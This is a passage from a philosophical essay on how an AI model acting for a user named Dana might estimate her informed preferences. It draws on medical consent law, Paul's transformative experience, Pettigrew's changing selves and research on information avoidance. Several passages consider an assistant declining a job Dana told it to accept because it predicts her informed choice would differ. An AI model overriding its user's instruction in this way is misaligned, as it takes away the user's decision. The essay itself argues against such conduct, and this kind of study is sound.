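The materiality test helps less with the rest of Dana's list. The undisclosed facts in all these cases concerned risks and alternatives, and the judges accepted the patient's values as given. Lady Hale wrote that a woman may value natural birth enough to accept its dangers, or may give it up to avoid them. Nobody claimed that a doctor should have told a patient where her wishes came from or offered her an argument about how to live. Dana might consider both significant, so the wording of the test could include them, but these cases give no reason to think that it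 should.

A doctor can disclose a fact without knowing how much it will matter to the patient. Whitaker's surgeon only had to recognize that she would care about a threat to her good eye. Whitaker could then have weighed a one in 14,000 chance of blindness against the hope of seeing with the other eye. Someone estimating her choice would have had to do that weighing for her. Likewise, the assistant may be certain that Dana would care about the long winters but have no idea whether they would change her mind. Telling her about such facts is easier than predicting how they would affect her choice, so the assistant should usually mention them before it relies on an estimate.

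Even an accurate prediction of a patient's choice does not give a doctor permission to act. McLellan was probably right about what diabetic mothers would choose if they knew the risk. If she had performed a caesarean on Montgomery without asking, she would have been following Montgomery's informed preference, but she would still have needed her consent. Dana has asked her assistant to accept the job. If it declines because she would decline if she knew about the debts, it similarly does something she has not authorized. If it tells her about the debts and waits, she can decide for herself.

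The law lets doctors treat an unconscious patient without consent when the need is urgent. The D.C. Circuit added that the harm from waiting must outweigh the harm the treatment threatens, and that the doctor should try to reach a relative if there is time. Dana's assistant could be in a similar position if it found the report on the debts while she was on a long flight and the offer was due to expire before she landed. It should first ask the employer for another day. If the employer refused, it would have to rely on its estimate.

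## Experiences whose character cannot be known in advance

If the assistant had to estimate Dana's choice while she was on that flight, it could tell the imagined Dana about the debts in one sentence. It could add that the commute takes fifty minutes and that the sun sets at half past three in December. But Dana would also care what living there was like, and she may not be able to learn that from any list of such facts.

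The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if a person can know what it is like only by having it. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) started a large debate about whether anyone can rationally choose such an experience. Her main example is having a first child, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives moving to a new country as another. Many of these experiences also change what a person values, which is a separate problem.

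### Mary and the colour red

Paul builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a room without colour. She has learned every physical fact about light, eyes and brains from black-and-white books and television. When she leaves and sees something red, she still seems to learn what it is like to see red.

Jackson used the story to argue that the physical facts are not all the facts. Paul takes no side on this, or on whether Mary learned a new fact, gained an ability, or came to know an old fact in a new way. Paul's argument requires only that Mary could not have known what red was like while she was in the room, because she had seen nothing similar enough to it.

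Paul also makes Mary more like an ordinary person. Jackson's Mary knows so much neuroscience that she might be able to predict which feelings red would cause in her. An ordinary person in the same room could not tell whether red would delight or terrify her. Even if she knew she would feel joy, she would not know how intense it would be. She therefore couldn't say how good or bad leaving would be for her.

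### Why the utilities are missing

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, applies this to someone who is deciding whether to have a child by reflecting on what it would be like. Her argument has four premises:

1. The person wants to choose between two lives by what each would be like for them.
2. To do this rationally, they need at least an approximate value for what each life would be like.
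3. They cannot know this value unless they know what the life is like.
4. They can know what one of the lives is like only by living it.

People who cannot know in advance what a life would be like cannot rationally choose or reject it on that basis, because comparing it with another life requires a value for both.

Uncertainty in decision theory usually concerns probabilities, but a person who cannot know what an experience will be like is missing a utility. Paul compares this person to someone who cannot value a lottery win because he doesn't know what the prize is. A made-up number might turn out to be right, but the person would have had no evidence for it.

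Rules for choosing without probabilities don't help, because they also require knowing how good or bad each outcome would be. A cautious diner in an unfamiliar restaurant might order the dish whose worst version is least bad. This works for steak and seafood if the diner has eaten similar things before, but not for a visitor to Australia who is choosing between marmalade and Vegemite and has never tasted anything like Vegemite. Paul argues that splitting the possibilities into "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" wouldn't help, because the visitor still wouldn't know how delicious or how disgusting.

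Several philosophers reject the first premise, according to Villiger's (2024) survey of the debate, *Transformative Experience*. They think people can often decide such matters without knowing what the outcome would be like. Kauppinen, for example, says people should choose something objectively valuable that builds on their past efforts and fits their commitments. If Dana could finish ten years' work only at this firm, she might have reason enough to go, whatever the evenings were like. Paul answers that the unknown part might be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else, and Villiger agrees with her.

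Dana's earlier numbers show how much this answer has to assume. The 10 she assigns to success includes a guess about daily life. Suppose the guess is wrong by x, so success is really worth 10 + x. With a 0.2 chance that the firm fails, accepting is worth 0.8 × (10 + x) + 0.2 × (-20) = 4 + 0.8x, which is above 0 whenever x is above -5. The assistant therefore only has to know whether it can expect x to be above -5. Paul's argument succeeds only if Dana has no evidence that would justify even that expectation. This is plausible for Mary, but less plausible for Dana, because both her current city and the new one have offices, trains and winters.

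### What the imagined Dana can be told

The assistant can't work out what Dana would want by imagining a Dana who has already lived abroad for two years, because it doesn't know what this Dana would think of the place. Fred's helper could imagine a better-informed Fred because the helper knew where the diamond was. If the assistant has no idea what life there is like, supposing that Dana knows is as uninformative as telling Fred that the diamond is in whichever box contains it.

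Paul allows that one kind of report would help. If a perfect physical duplicate of you had a child and then told you what value to put on the experience, you could use that value in a calculation, though you still wouldn't know what having a child was like. Paul sets the duplicate aside as science fiction, but the example separates two things that the imagined Dana doesn't know. A sentence could tell her the value of life abroad, if anyone knew it, but not what that life is like.

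Paul would not be satisfied with a choice made this way. According to Villiger, she thinks people choose authentically only when they imagine the outcome for themselves, and that giving this up would be "unappealing in the extreme". That may be a good reason for Dana not to hand over the decision, but it doesn't suggest that an estimate of her preference would be wrong, since the assistant is only predicting her choice. The assistant has no duplicate to consult, so it has to look for weaker evidence of the value.

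### Similar experiences and imagination

Dana may have done something similar before, but Paul doubts that resemblances help much in knowing what a new experience will be like. Paul cites the philosopher David Lewis, who pointed out that telling someone Vegemite tastes a bit like Marmite is no use if they have tasted neither. She also thinks that looking after other people's children is too different from having one's own, partly because it doesn't produce the same bodily changes.

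The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies, including Harman's argument that someone who has helped to bring up a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has at least some evidence about parenthood. Paul responds that if the earlier experience was similar enough, it was the transformative one, and having a child afterwards would not be. This preserves her definition, but it means that the same move abroad could be epistemically transformative for Dana and not for a colleague who had spent a year in the country as a student. The assistant therefore can't tell from the kind of decision whether Dana lacks the relevant knowledge, and has to find out what she has already done.

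Past experiences don't have to be very similar to a new one to be useful. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that resemblances give people partial knowledge of a new experience, and that this is often enough to judge how likely they are to find it desirable. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations are enough for a rational choice. New parents can expect to be short of sleep and money, for example, and many people know what both are like. Dana may have lived alone, worked through a dark winter and struggled in a foreign language, though perhaps never all at once. Together they could be worse than she would guess from each one separately, because a dark winter may be harder with nobody to talk to.

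Kind thinks the difference between experiences that people can imagine and those they can't is one of degree. Someone who can picture an evening of babysitting can gradually build up from there to imagining parenthood, and some people are better at this than others. Arpaly blames many failures of imagination on details that don't occur to people. Few have considered, for example, that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. An assistant could help by pointing out such details. If it told Dana that her friends in her old time zone will be asleep by the time she gets home from work, she might picture her evenings much more accurately.

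Villiger also cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), who found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no less accurately than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against treating unfamiliar experiences as a special case. But Dana still has little reason to trust her predictions, since people are rather bad at predicting their feelings about familiar outcomes too.

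### Reasoning from kinds of experience

People can also judge a new thing by the kind of thing it is. Zimmerman and Ullman (2020) built a computer model of this reasoning. The model sorts foods into nested categories, so that green grapes are a kind of grape and grapes are a kind of fruit. Each food has a taste, a shape and a colour. Among grapes, for example, colour varies a lot but shape and taste vary much less.

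The model was given experience of green grapes, which it valued highly, and green broccoli, which it did not. It was then shown something yellow and shaped like a grape. Because shape is a better guide than colour to what a food is, the model classed the new thing as a grape and predicted that it would taste like green grapes and so have a similar value. The model could also create a new category at any level, in case the new thing was an unfamiliar fruit or an entirely unfamiliar kind of food.

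Zimmerman and Ullman chose the settings that determine how much each feature varies, so the result shows that such an inference can be reasonable, not that people's inferences are accurate. They accept that the method provides little basis for inference when someone is considering a wholly new sense, such as hearing for a person born deaf. Dana's case lies between the grape and the new sense. She may expect a few lonely months and then a circle of friends if she classes the job as another move to a new city, but she will expect something much better if she classes it as a longer version of a holiday she once enjoyed there. The assistant has to decide which category best predicts her life there, and it would be unwise to choose the holiday just because it was in the same country.

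### Reports from people who have moved

The obvious people to ask are those who have already moved. Suppose that the firm cannot fail, so we can ignore the debts, and that Dana rates her life at home 5 out of 10. Among people who made the same move, 60 per cent rate their new life 9 and 40 per cent rate it 1. If Dana has the same chances, her expected rating after moving is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.8, so she should go. She can do this calculation without knowing what a 9 feels like.

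Now suppose a third of the movers didn't speak the local language, and only 20 per cent of them rate their life 9.

| People who moved | Share who rate it 9 | Share who rate it 1 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 5.8 |
| Those who spoke the language | 80% | 20% | 7.4 |
| Those who did not | 20% | 80% | 2.6 |

If Dana doesn't speak the language, moving is worth 2.6 and she should stay. The philosopher Sarah Moss uses a similar case to defend the claim that people cannot know what a transformative experience will be like. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline an epidural does not know that she has a 50 per cent chance of a miraculous experience. According to Moss, a woman who can't rule out declining one doesn't know this either. Moss calls the group who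 decline an epidural an alternative reference class.

Dana can decide without knowledge of this kind if she has reasonable probabilities. Suppose she speaks the language a little, and the assistant isn't sure which group she resembles. If p is the chance that she will fare like those who don't speak it, moving is worth 2.6p + 7.4(1 - p), which is more than the 5 that staying is worth if p is below one half. If the assistant knows nothing about her language skills and gives her the same one-in-three chance as any other mover of not speaking it, asking her raises the expected value of her choice by 0.8, because she could stay if she didn't speak it and go if she did.

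Moss's point is harder to answer when nobody has recorded the trait that matters. For example, the survey may have asked about language but not about how often people used to see their parents. Paul makes a related complaint about people who dismiss the research on parenthood. Some studies find that parents with children at home are on average less satisfied with their lives, though the results are mixed. Paul objects that people who expect to be exceptions usually have no evidence that they are. She suspects that better data would be of limited help, because people would still have to know which group they would end up in.

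Paul also thinks it would be bizarre to decide by the averages alone. She imagines Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy but stays childless because of the statistics. But the statistics could take Sally's belief into account as one of her traits. The assistant could likewise look at how the move turned out for people who had been as eager to go as Dana is, which would treat her eagerness as evidence without assuming that it is right.

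The calculation also assumes that Dana and the movers use the scale in the same way. If Dana would call their 9 a 7, moving is worth only 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.6, and she should stay. A survey could make the move look better than it is by leaving out those who hated the place and went home. Asking people to compare their new life with the one they left would help, but the standards of those who have lived abroad for years may have changed since they moved.

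### Choosing for the sake of finding out

According to Villiger, Paul's own solution in her book is that people can rationally choose a transformative experience for its *revelatory value*, the value of discovering what it is like, whether it turns out well or badly. Dana would ask whether she wanted to find out what living abroad was like, not whether she would enjoy it.

Someone considering a first skydive can reasonably decide by asking whether they want to find out what it is like. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023) point out in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* that a person who has liked most of the new activities they have tried has good evidence that finding out will be worth it. They don't think this approach helps when the experience may also change the person's values, because it may then change how the person values discovery.

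Villiger lists three further criticisms. First, if an unknown experience can be bad enough to outweigh every other consideration, it can also outweigh the value of discovery. Second, it is unclear what kind of value discovery has. If that value depends on what the discovery feels like, nobody can know it in advance, and if it doesn't, it is one more consideration of the kind that Paul says cannot settle the choice alone. Third, the value of discovery doesn't help someone choose between two unknown lives. If Dana had offers from two foreign cities, she would discover something whichever she chose.

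The first criticism seems decisive unless Dana has some evidence about how bad life abroad could be. If she has that evidence, she can count discovery as one benefit among others, as people who like travelling presumably do. An assistant that knows Dana enjoys new places can give that some weight in its estimate, but it shouldn't assume she values discovery just because it can't predict anything else.

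### Consent to an unknown outcome

Patients often face this problem when they agree to major surgery. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon describe a 55-year-old with cancer of the tongue and the floor of the mouth. Surgeons plan to remove the cancer and rebuild the area with tissue from the forearm. They explain in depth how this will affect eating, drinking and speaking, and the patient is satisfied with the explanation. Six months later the patient feels low and resentful. The patient accepts that the surgeons explained what to expect, but is unhappy in a way that is hard to put into words.

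Under British guidelines, patients can make their own decision only if they can understand, retain and use the relevant information and communicate a choice. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon doubt that patients can use information about an outcome they are unable to value. They think this puts doctors in a dilemma. A doctor who treats an operation as transformative has no basis for choosing what to tell the patient, while one who treats the decision as ordinary has to judge when the patient knows enough, even though no amount of information will enable the patient to value the outcome.

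Another of their cases suggests that they overstate the problem. A 50-year-old loses a middle finger to a circular saw. Surgeons can close the wound or try to reattach the finger, which would mean months of physiotherapy. The patient wants to get back to work, chooses to have the wound closed, and three months later still thinks this was right. The patient had never lived without the finger but could still use what the doctors said about recovery times. Even the patient with mouth cancer could easily use one fact, that the disease would probably lead to a painful death without surgery.

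Villiger has replied more generally to the claim that patients can't consent to what they have never experienced. One of his arguments concerns people who want a healthy leg amputated because it doesn't fit their sense of their body. Many of them tie the leg up and use crutches or a wheelchair, which gives them some idea of life without it. In one study, 21 people with this condition who had an amputation were very happy with their bodies afterwards. But the study is small, and Villiger says of low rates of regret that people may be content because a treatment changed them, not because they understood it beforehand. The same could be true here.

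His other argument is better. Informed consent exists so that patients, not their doctors, decide what happens to them. A doctor can tell a patient that nobody knows what the result will be like for her, and she can understand this and decide whether to take the risk. If her ignorance made consent impossible, doctors would have to refuse her the treatment, and she would lose the choice that informed consent is meant to protect.

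There is a similar dispute about abortion. *Can unpredictability undermine consent* (Sakr, 2025) describes Joona Räsänen's argument that an abortion may change a person's values and outlook in ways she can't fully grasp beforehand, so her consent may be less secure than people assume. Sakr answers that the law requires disclosure and a voluntary choice, but doesn't require patients to foresee who they will become. He would rather support patients with timely care, unbiased information, counselling that doesn't steer them, and protection from coercion.

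This answer settles what the law requires, but Räsänen could still say that the law requires too little. Sakr's second point is stronger. Giving birth and raising a child are at least as unpredictable as an abortion, yet nobody demands special consent procedures for continuing a pregnancy. If not knowing what an outcome will be like is a reason against choosing it, that reason applies to both options. An assistant could easily make the same mistake with Dana by treating its uncertainty about life abroad as a reason for her to decline the job, even though five more years at home might also surprise her.

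Dana can accept the job while admitting that she has no idea what the evenings will be like. Her assistant can't predict her informed preference without putting a value on those evenings, so it has more reason to leave this part of the decision to her than it had with the debts. It can describe the place, pass on what other people say about it and tell her how little these reports may apply to her. If the employer will wait, it can also suggest that she rent a room there for a week in January and commute to the office.

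## Experiences that change what a person wants

If the assistant imagines Dana after two years in the new city, the imagined Dana would know what the evenings there were like, but she might no longer want the kind of evening that the real Dana wants. Paul calls an experience *personally transformative* if it changes a person's core preferences or values. Living abroad could change Dana in this way as well as inform her, so the assistant may be relying on the judgment of someone whose goals differ from hers.

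In 2006, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called such choices "big decisions". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought they change the core of who someone is and are hard to reverse. Because a big decision changes some of the beliefs and desires people use to make choices, she suggested that they try to act reasonably instead of looking for the best option. They could do this by keeping the break with their old life small and making it possible to go back. For example, a couple might live together before they marry.

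Dana could similarly ask her present employer to keep her job open for a year. This would protect her if she hated the new city. It would protect her less against a change in her values, because she might already have the new values when she decided, at the end of the year, whether to come home.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew uses emigration as an example of a big decision in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short article with the same title as his book. He cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that migrants' values shift to fit the society they join, because moving replaces their whole social environment.

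### Learning of a change and undergoing it

Paul's 2014 book opens with a choice about whether to become a vampire. Everyone who has become one is glad of it, but vampires judge their lives by vampire values. Their reports are good evidence that you would be content as a vampire, but they don't show that you have any reason, by your present values, to become one.

In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) describes a similar worry about government policies that steer people towards a choice without forcing them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein had proposed to test such policies by whether they leave people better off in those people's own judgment. Paul and Sunstein later objected that people may approve of a policy afterwards only because it changed their values.

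An estimate of Dana's informed preference could therefore include the fact that her values would change, which the imagined Dana can weigh by her current values. Alternatively, it could include the changed values themselves, in which case she would judge by those instead.

Suppose the firm cannot fail. Once the imagined Dana knows everything else the assistant can tell her about the job, she values going at 3 and staying at 5, so she would decline the job that the real Dana asked for. If she goes, she will come to value going at 9. If she stays, her values won't change.

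Telling the imagined Dana about this change might affect her decision. If she cares a lot about being content, she might rate going at 6 instead of 3. If the change would involve caring less about her parents, she might lower her rating to 1. Either way, her present values determine how she weighs the news. If the assistant instead gives her the values she would have later, she rates going at 9 and accepts, but only because the assistant has replaced her utilities.

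### Averaging over the selves on each path

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a compromise between present and later values. He treats a person as a group made up of their past, present and future selves, with the present self acting as its chief executive. The value of a path is a weighted average of how much each self who exists on that path values it:

Value of a path = Σ (weight of a self on that path) × (value that self gives the path)

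The weights on each path add up to 1. If the later Dana's weight is w and the present Dana's is 1 − w, going is worth 3(1 − w) + 9w = 3 + 6w. Staying is worth 5 whatever the weights, because both selves on that path value it at 5. So going is better when w is more than one third.

| Weight of the later Dana | Value of going | Value of staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | Stay |
| 1/4 | 4.5 | 5 | Stay |
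| 1/3 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 1/2 | 6 | 5 | Go |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | Go |

The figure of 3 must exclude any concern Dana already has for her later self's wishes, because the average would otherwise count that concern twice. Pettigrew distinguishes the utilities that record what a self values from the "decision-making" utilities produced by averaging them.

He doesn't average beliefs in the same way. The selves all aim to believe what is true, so the present self can use the best evidence it has, including evidence about how likely the change is. If the later Dana has a weight of one half, but there is only a 0.6 chance that her values will change, going is worth 3 + 6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 4.8, so she stays. At that weight, she should go only if the chance is above two thirds.

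The formula also leaves out whether the later Dana would be glad she went. Pettigrew uses two menus to show why. On one, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. On the other, you take a pill that makes you hate lemon sorbet, and hate dark chocolate ice cream slightly less than the sorbet, and then you get the ice cream. You wish you had the other dessert on the first menu and are glad you don't on the second, but the first is obviously the better meal. Being glad of a choice shows only that you rank it above the alternative, not how much you value either one. Dana might be glad of her choice whether she goes or stays, in which case her gladness gives her no reason to prefer either.

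### What could justify the weights

If every year of Dana's life counted equally, her later values would usually outweigh her earlier ones. For example, if she spent ten years abroad and her values changed after the third, going would be worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.2. Pettigrew denies that rationality requires equal weights, because equal weights can leave people alienated from their own decisions. He thinks that rationality rarely settles the weights, but he suggests that people give more weight to the selves with whom they are more closely connected. He takes this idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

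Sacrifice can connect a person's past and present selves. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who spent years practising music when she could have been with her friends, but has just lost interest in it and wants to study physics. He thinks she may give some weight to the wishes of the past selves who did that work, much as a granddaughter may consider the wishes of a grandmother who went without things for her sake.

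Dana's past could matter in the same way. Suppose that at twenty she gave up her evenings to learn the language, and at that time valued going at 9 and staying at 2. If her past, present and later selves have weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, going is worth 1.8 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 5.4 and staying is worth 0.4 + 3 + 1 = 4.4, so she goes. If the past self is left out and the other two weights stay in proportion, the later self has a weight of one quarter and Dana stays.

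Shared memories and beliefs are another connection, and people have a reason to discount distant selves because they share fewer of these with them. Shared values are a third. In Parfit's example, a young Russian socialist expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. He fears losing his ideals as he ages, so he asks his wife to promise to hold him to the plan even if he later begs her not to. People can normally release others from promises made to them, but Parfit thinks she should refuse the older man because he is, in an ethically important sense, someone else.

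If a later self gets less weight the more her values differ from the present self's, she can't determine the choice just by wanting something more intensely. Suppose the later Dana would value going at 21, but her values would differ so much from Dana's present ones that her weight fell to 0.1. Going would be worth 3 + 18 × 0.1 = 4.8, and Dana would stay.

However, a person's judgment of how far values have diverged depends partly on whether she likes the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports studies in which people treated morality and personality as the most central parts of the self, and saw negative or unwanted changes as more drastic than others. If Dana judges the distance herself, she may give her later self less weight mainly because she dislikes what that self will want, which would favour her present values a second time.

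Paul objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. This is a serious objection to telling Dana to think about her own life this way, but it matters less for an assistant, which is already working out what somebody else wants. The assistant's greater difficulty is that it can't calculate the weights from facts about the job, because Pettigrew leaves them largely up to Dana.

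### Comparing one self's numbers with another's

The average makes sense only if both selves use the same scale. As with a temperature scale, we can change a utility function's zero and the size of its units without changing what it represents. If the later Dana's 9 corresponds to 6 on the present Dana's scale, going is worth 3 + 3w, and the later Dana needs a weight of more than two thirds for going to be the better choice. If it corresponds to 4.5, going is not the better choice at any weight.

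Pettigrew rejects the simple solution of scoring everyone's worst outcome as 0 and their best as 1. If someone kept imagining more horrible tortures, his worst outcome would get worse, so a lemon ice cream would score higher even though he enjoyed it no more than before.

His own solution compares differences in value. Suppose Dana once valued going abroad at 3 and a dream job at home at 9. After some years abroad, she judges that the value she places on life there has risen by as much as the old gap between the two options. That gap was 6, so she now values her life abroad at 3 + 6 = 9 on her old scale. A second comparison of this kind would fix the rest of her new scale. It seems reasonable to ask this of someone who remembers her old preferences well, but Dana's assistant needs the answer before she goes. It could ask people who have already moved, if it trusts their memories of what they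 used to want.

Ratings of illness and disability raise the same difficulty. According to Pettigrew, some people report much lower well-being just after a calamity but soon return to roughly their earlier ratings. Perhaps they have seen worse possibilities than they had imagined and have stretched their scale to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that research on how disabled people judge their own welfare also suggests that such comparisons are hard.

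A healthy person might rate life with kidney failure at 4 out of 10, while a patient rates it at 7. The healthy person may have pictured the treatment and forgotten that patients still have friends and music, in which case the estimate should correct the mistake. The patient may mean by 7 what the healthy person means by 4, in which case they don't disagree. Or the patient may have come to care less about work and more about quiet afternoons. A helper has to choose between two sets of values only in this last case, but can't tell from the ratings alone which case it is.

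Pettigrew adds that the result of averaging can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. He recommends including everything that any of the selves would care about. Dana's assistant would therefore have to describe the local schools if she might come to care about them.

### Judging by one set of values

An assistant could avoid choosing weights by using only Dana's present values. This is less short-sighted than it sounds. Pettigrew imagines a pension scheme that offers Erik a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety. If he wants it for the excitement, his present values give him a reason to refuse, because he probably won't feel any.

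The rule seems harsher when the later self has different goals. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that when he retires he will want to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign. That may be right, but under the rule he would also have to sign if the agreement covered his whole pension, and then it seems wrong for his older self to have no say.

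Using only the later values has the opposite fault. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) argues that only how you feel about a life while you are leading it counts. He considers someone who will wish they were single if they marry, and wish they were married if they don't. On his view, how they would have felt about the life they never led is irrelevant. For Dana, this appears to mean comparing the 9 she would give her life abroad with the 5 she would give her life at home, so she should go.

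The objection is that people can adapt to bad conditions. Suppose someone in an oppressive society can either campaign for modest reforms or learn to approve of things as they are. Her past, present and later selves would all value the reformed society at 4. Her past and present selves value the unreformed one at 2, but if she learned to approve of it, her later self would value it at 9. If only her later self's values count, she should learn to approve. The same is true if all three selves count equally, because the unreformed society then averages about 4.3, which is still more than 4. Pettigrew finds this conclusion monstrous. In less extreme cases, he says, we might accuse the person of selling out.

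### Changes that a person wants or welcomes

A helper could instead count only the changes that both selves endorse. Suppose 4 points of the rise in Dana's valuation would come from learning to love the mountains and 2 from ceasing to miss her parents. The later Dana is happy with both changes, but the present Dana would welcome the first and is appalled by the second. If the assistant leaves out those 2 points, the later Dana values going at 7. Going is then worth 3 + 4w, and the later Dana needs a weight of more than one half for going to be the better choice.

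This rule excludes learning to approve of oppression, since the person objects to that change beforehand. But it also lets a bigot veto becoming more tolerant, and it can rule out improvements that make people harder to please. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh knows that writing her novel would raise her literary standards so far that she would wish she hadn't written it. That regret wouldn't make her higher standards a change for the worse.

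Some people want to hold a value before they hold it. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more, like his friend Gail. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls trying to acquire a value *aspiration*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her account, someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur can't yet appreciate what connoisseurs appreciate, but can still act rationally on a provisional reason to learn. Callard thinks aspiration often makes a big change less abrupt than it looks, since people may spend years preparing for it.

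An assistant can look for evidence that a person aspires to the values she would later have. If Dana has spent two winters struggling through novels in the local language because she wants to care about them as people there do, she has already given her later self some authority over what is worth wanting, which she wouldn't have done if she only wanted the salary. This seems a better reason for including her later values than a prediction that she will be pleased with them. But a person can aspire to one change without aspiring to everything that comes with it. Dana may long to love the novels without wanting to care any less about her parents.

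### Advance directives

In medicine, a patient's preferences have often already changed by the time someone has to choose a treatment. An advance directive is a document specifying the treatment a person wants if they become unable to decide for themselves. Paul's *Whose Preferences?* discusses Mrs. Black, who preferred not to receive life-prolonging treatment if she could no longer recognize her friends and family. She now has dementia and can't recognize them, but she is happy and prefers to be treated.

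According to Paul, Mrs. Black has no higher-order preference that settles the conflict, and there is no fact about what she prefers beyond what she preferred before and what she prefers now. Paul concludes that families shouldn't rely on the directive as a guide to what a patient like her wants, and adds that they shouldn't blame themselves for failing to reconcile the two preferences.

It still matters why Mrs. Black wrote the directive. If she expected to be miserable, she was mistaken, and she might well have chosen treatment had she known she would be content. If she thought that a life without recognizing her family was not worth prolonging however pleasant it felt, knowing this would not have changed her decision, and more information would not resolve the conflict. Her family could try to find out which reason she had.

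A rule of using present values would favour treating Mrs. Black, because she wants the treatment now. Anyone who uses Dana's present values but follows Mrs. Black's directive therefore needs a reason other than timing. They might say that Mrs. Black understood the decision when she wrote the directive and no longer does. This is a reasonable reason to give her earlier wishes some authority, but it doesn't show that her present contentment counts for nothing. It also doesn't apply to Dana, who would still understand her choices after two years abroad.

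If Dana's assistant can reach her, it can ask whether she wants to give her later self more than a third of the weight. If it can't reach her before the offer expires, her request to accept is evidence of what she would say. She may have asked for this because she expects the move to change her and is happy to let it. If the assistant declined because Dana now values staying at 5 and going at 3, it would be assuming that she gives her later self less than a third of the weight, and nothing it knows about the job would support that assumption.

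## Facts a person prefers not to know

Dana has asked not to see her genetic test result. The strict rule about means would still include the result if it affected how well the job served her ends, and Good's theorem about free evidence implies that she should want to see it. The law lets patients decline to hear about risks, but it doesn't settle whether someone acting for a patient may use a fact that the patient did not want to hear.

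*Information avoidance* is declining to learn something that would take little or no money or effort to find out. People do it often, for reasons that have different implications for Dana's request.

### How often people decline to know

*Cassandra's Regret* (Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, 2017) reports interviews with nationally representative samples of 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, who were asked whether they would want to know certain facts today. In Germany, 89.5 per cent did not want to know when their partner would die, and 4 per cent did. The figures for their own death were almost the same, and 86.5 per cent would not want to know when they married whether the marriage would end in divorce. Between 40 and 70 per cent also declined more pleasant news, such as what they were getting for Christmas or the result of a football match they had recorded. Only 1 per cent wanted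 to know everything.

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero picked events that seemed likely to make people hesitate, and nobody could have told the participants when they would die. Medical tests are better evidence because people can refuse them. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) combined 92 studies and six survey datasets, covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. About 30 per cent avoided medical information or were likely to. The rate was 24 per cent for diabetes, 29 per cent for cancer, 32 per cent for HIV, 40 per cent for Huntington's disease and 41 per cent for Alzheimer's. People seem less willing to learn about diseases that doctors can't treat, although the Alzheimer's figure comes from only three studies and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 81 per cent.

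Avoidance was only weakly correlated with anxiety (0.14) and not correlated with how threatening people found the disease. It was more strongly correlated with stigma (0.36), feeling overloaded by information (0.26) and trust in the medical system (-0.25, so people who trusted it avoided less). Some of these people may have objected to the medical system or the amount of information, and not to the facts themselves.

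Huntington's disease is the closest parallel to Dana's case. It is an incurable inherited brain disease that gradually affects movement, thought and behaviour. Each child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it, and a blood test can show whether they have. Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 Years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, counted 9,407 predictive tests at 23 British centres between 1993 and 2014. They estimated that 17.4 per cent of people in the UK at 50 per cent risk had taken the test. The most common reason for taking it, given in 70.5 per cent of cases, was to reduce uncertainty.

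This leaves more than 80 per cent untested, twice the rate of avoidance that Offer and colleagues report for the disease. The two figures measure different things, because someone who has never taken the test may not know about the family illness or may still be deciding. Offer and colleagues also pooled studies of different groups, and some people who tell a researcher that they would take a test never do. According to *Huntington's disease*, a 2024 guide for hospital doctors, the main reason for low uptake is that no treatment changes the course of the disease.

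Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied people at risk of Huntington's disease. Few got tested, even though the test cost little and predicted the disease perfectly, but testing became more common as a person's risk rose. Untested people were optimistic about their health and made decisions, such as when to retire, as if they did not have the disease, while people who knew they had it decided differently. Oster and colleagues suggest that people choose their beliefs partly for how those beliefs feel. Huntington's can also make people less aware of their own symptoms (*Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*), which could make some of them optimistic without their choosing to be.

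### Ignorance as an excuse

People also avoid learning how their choices affect others. In a game that researchers introduced in 2007, a player chooses between receiving $6 and $5. Another person gets either $1 or $5 depending on the choice, but the player doesn't know which option is better for that person. The player can find out for free by clicking a button. In the original experiment, 44 per cent of players chose without finding out.

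*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) analysed 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this kind. Forty per cent avoided the information, and the chance to avoid it made altruistic choices 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone was informed. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that the avoidance rate ranged from 16 to 73 per cent across 14 studies of the original game. The rate depends heavily on the design. Far fewer players stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively whether to look, and fewer still when the information appeared unless they declined it. Grossman and Hua accept that some players were not paying attention.

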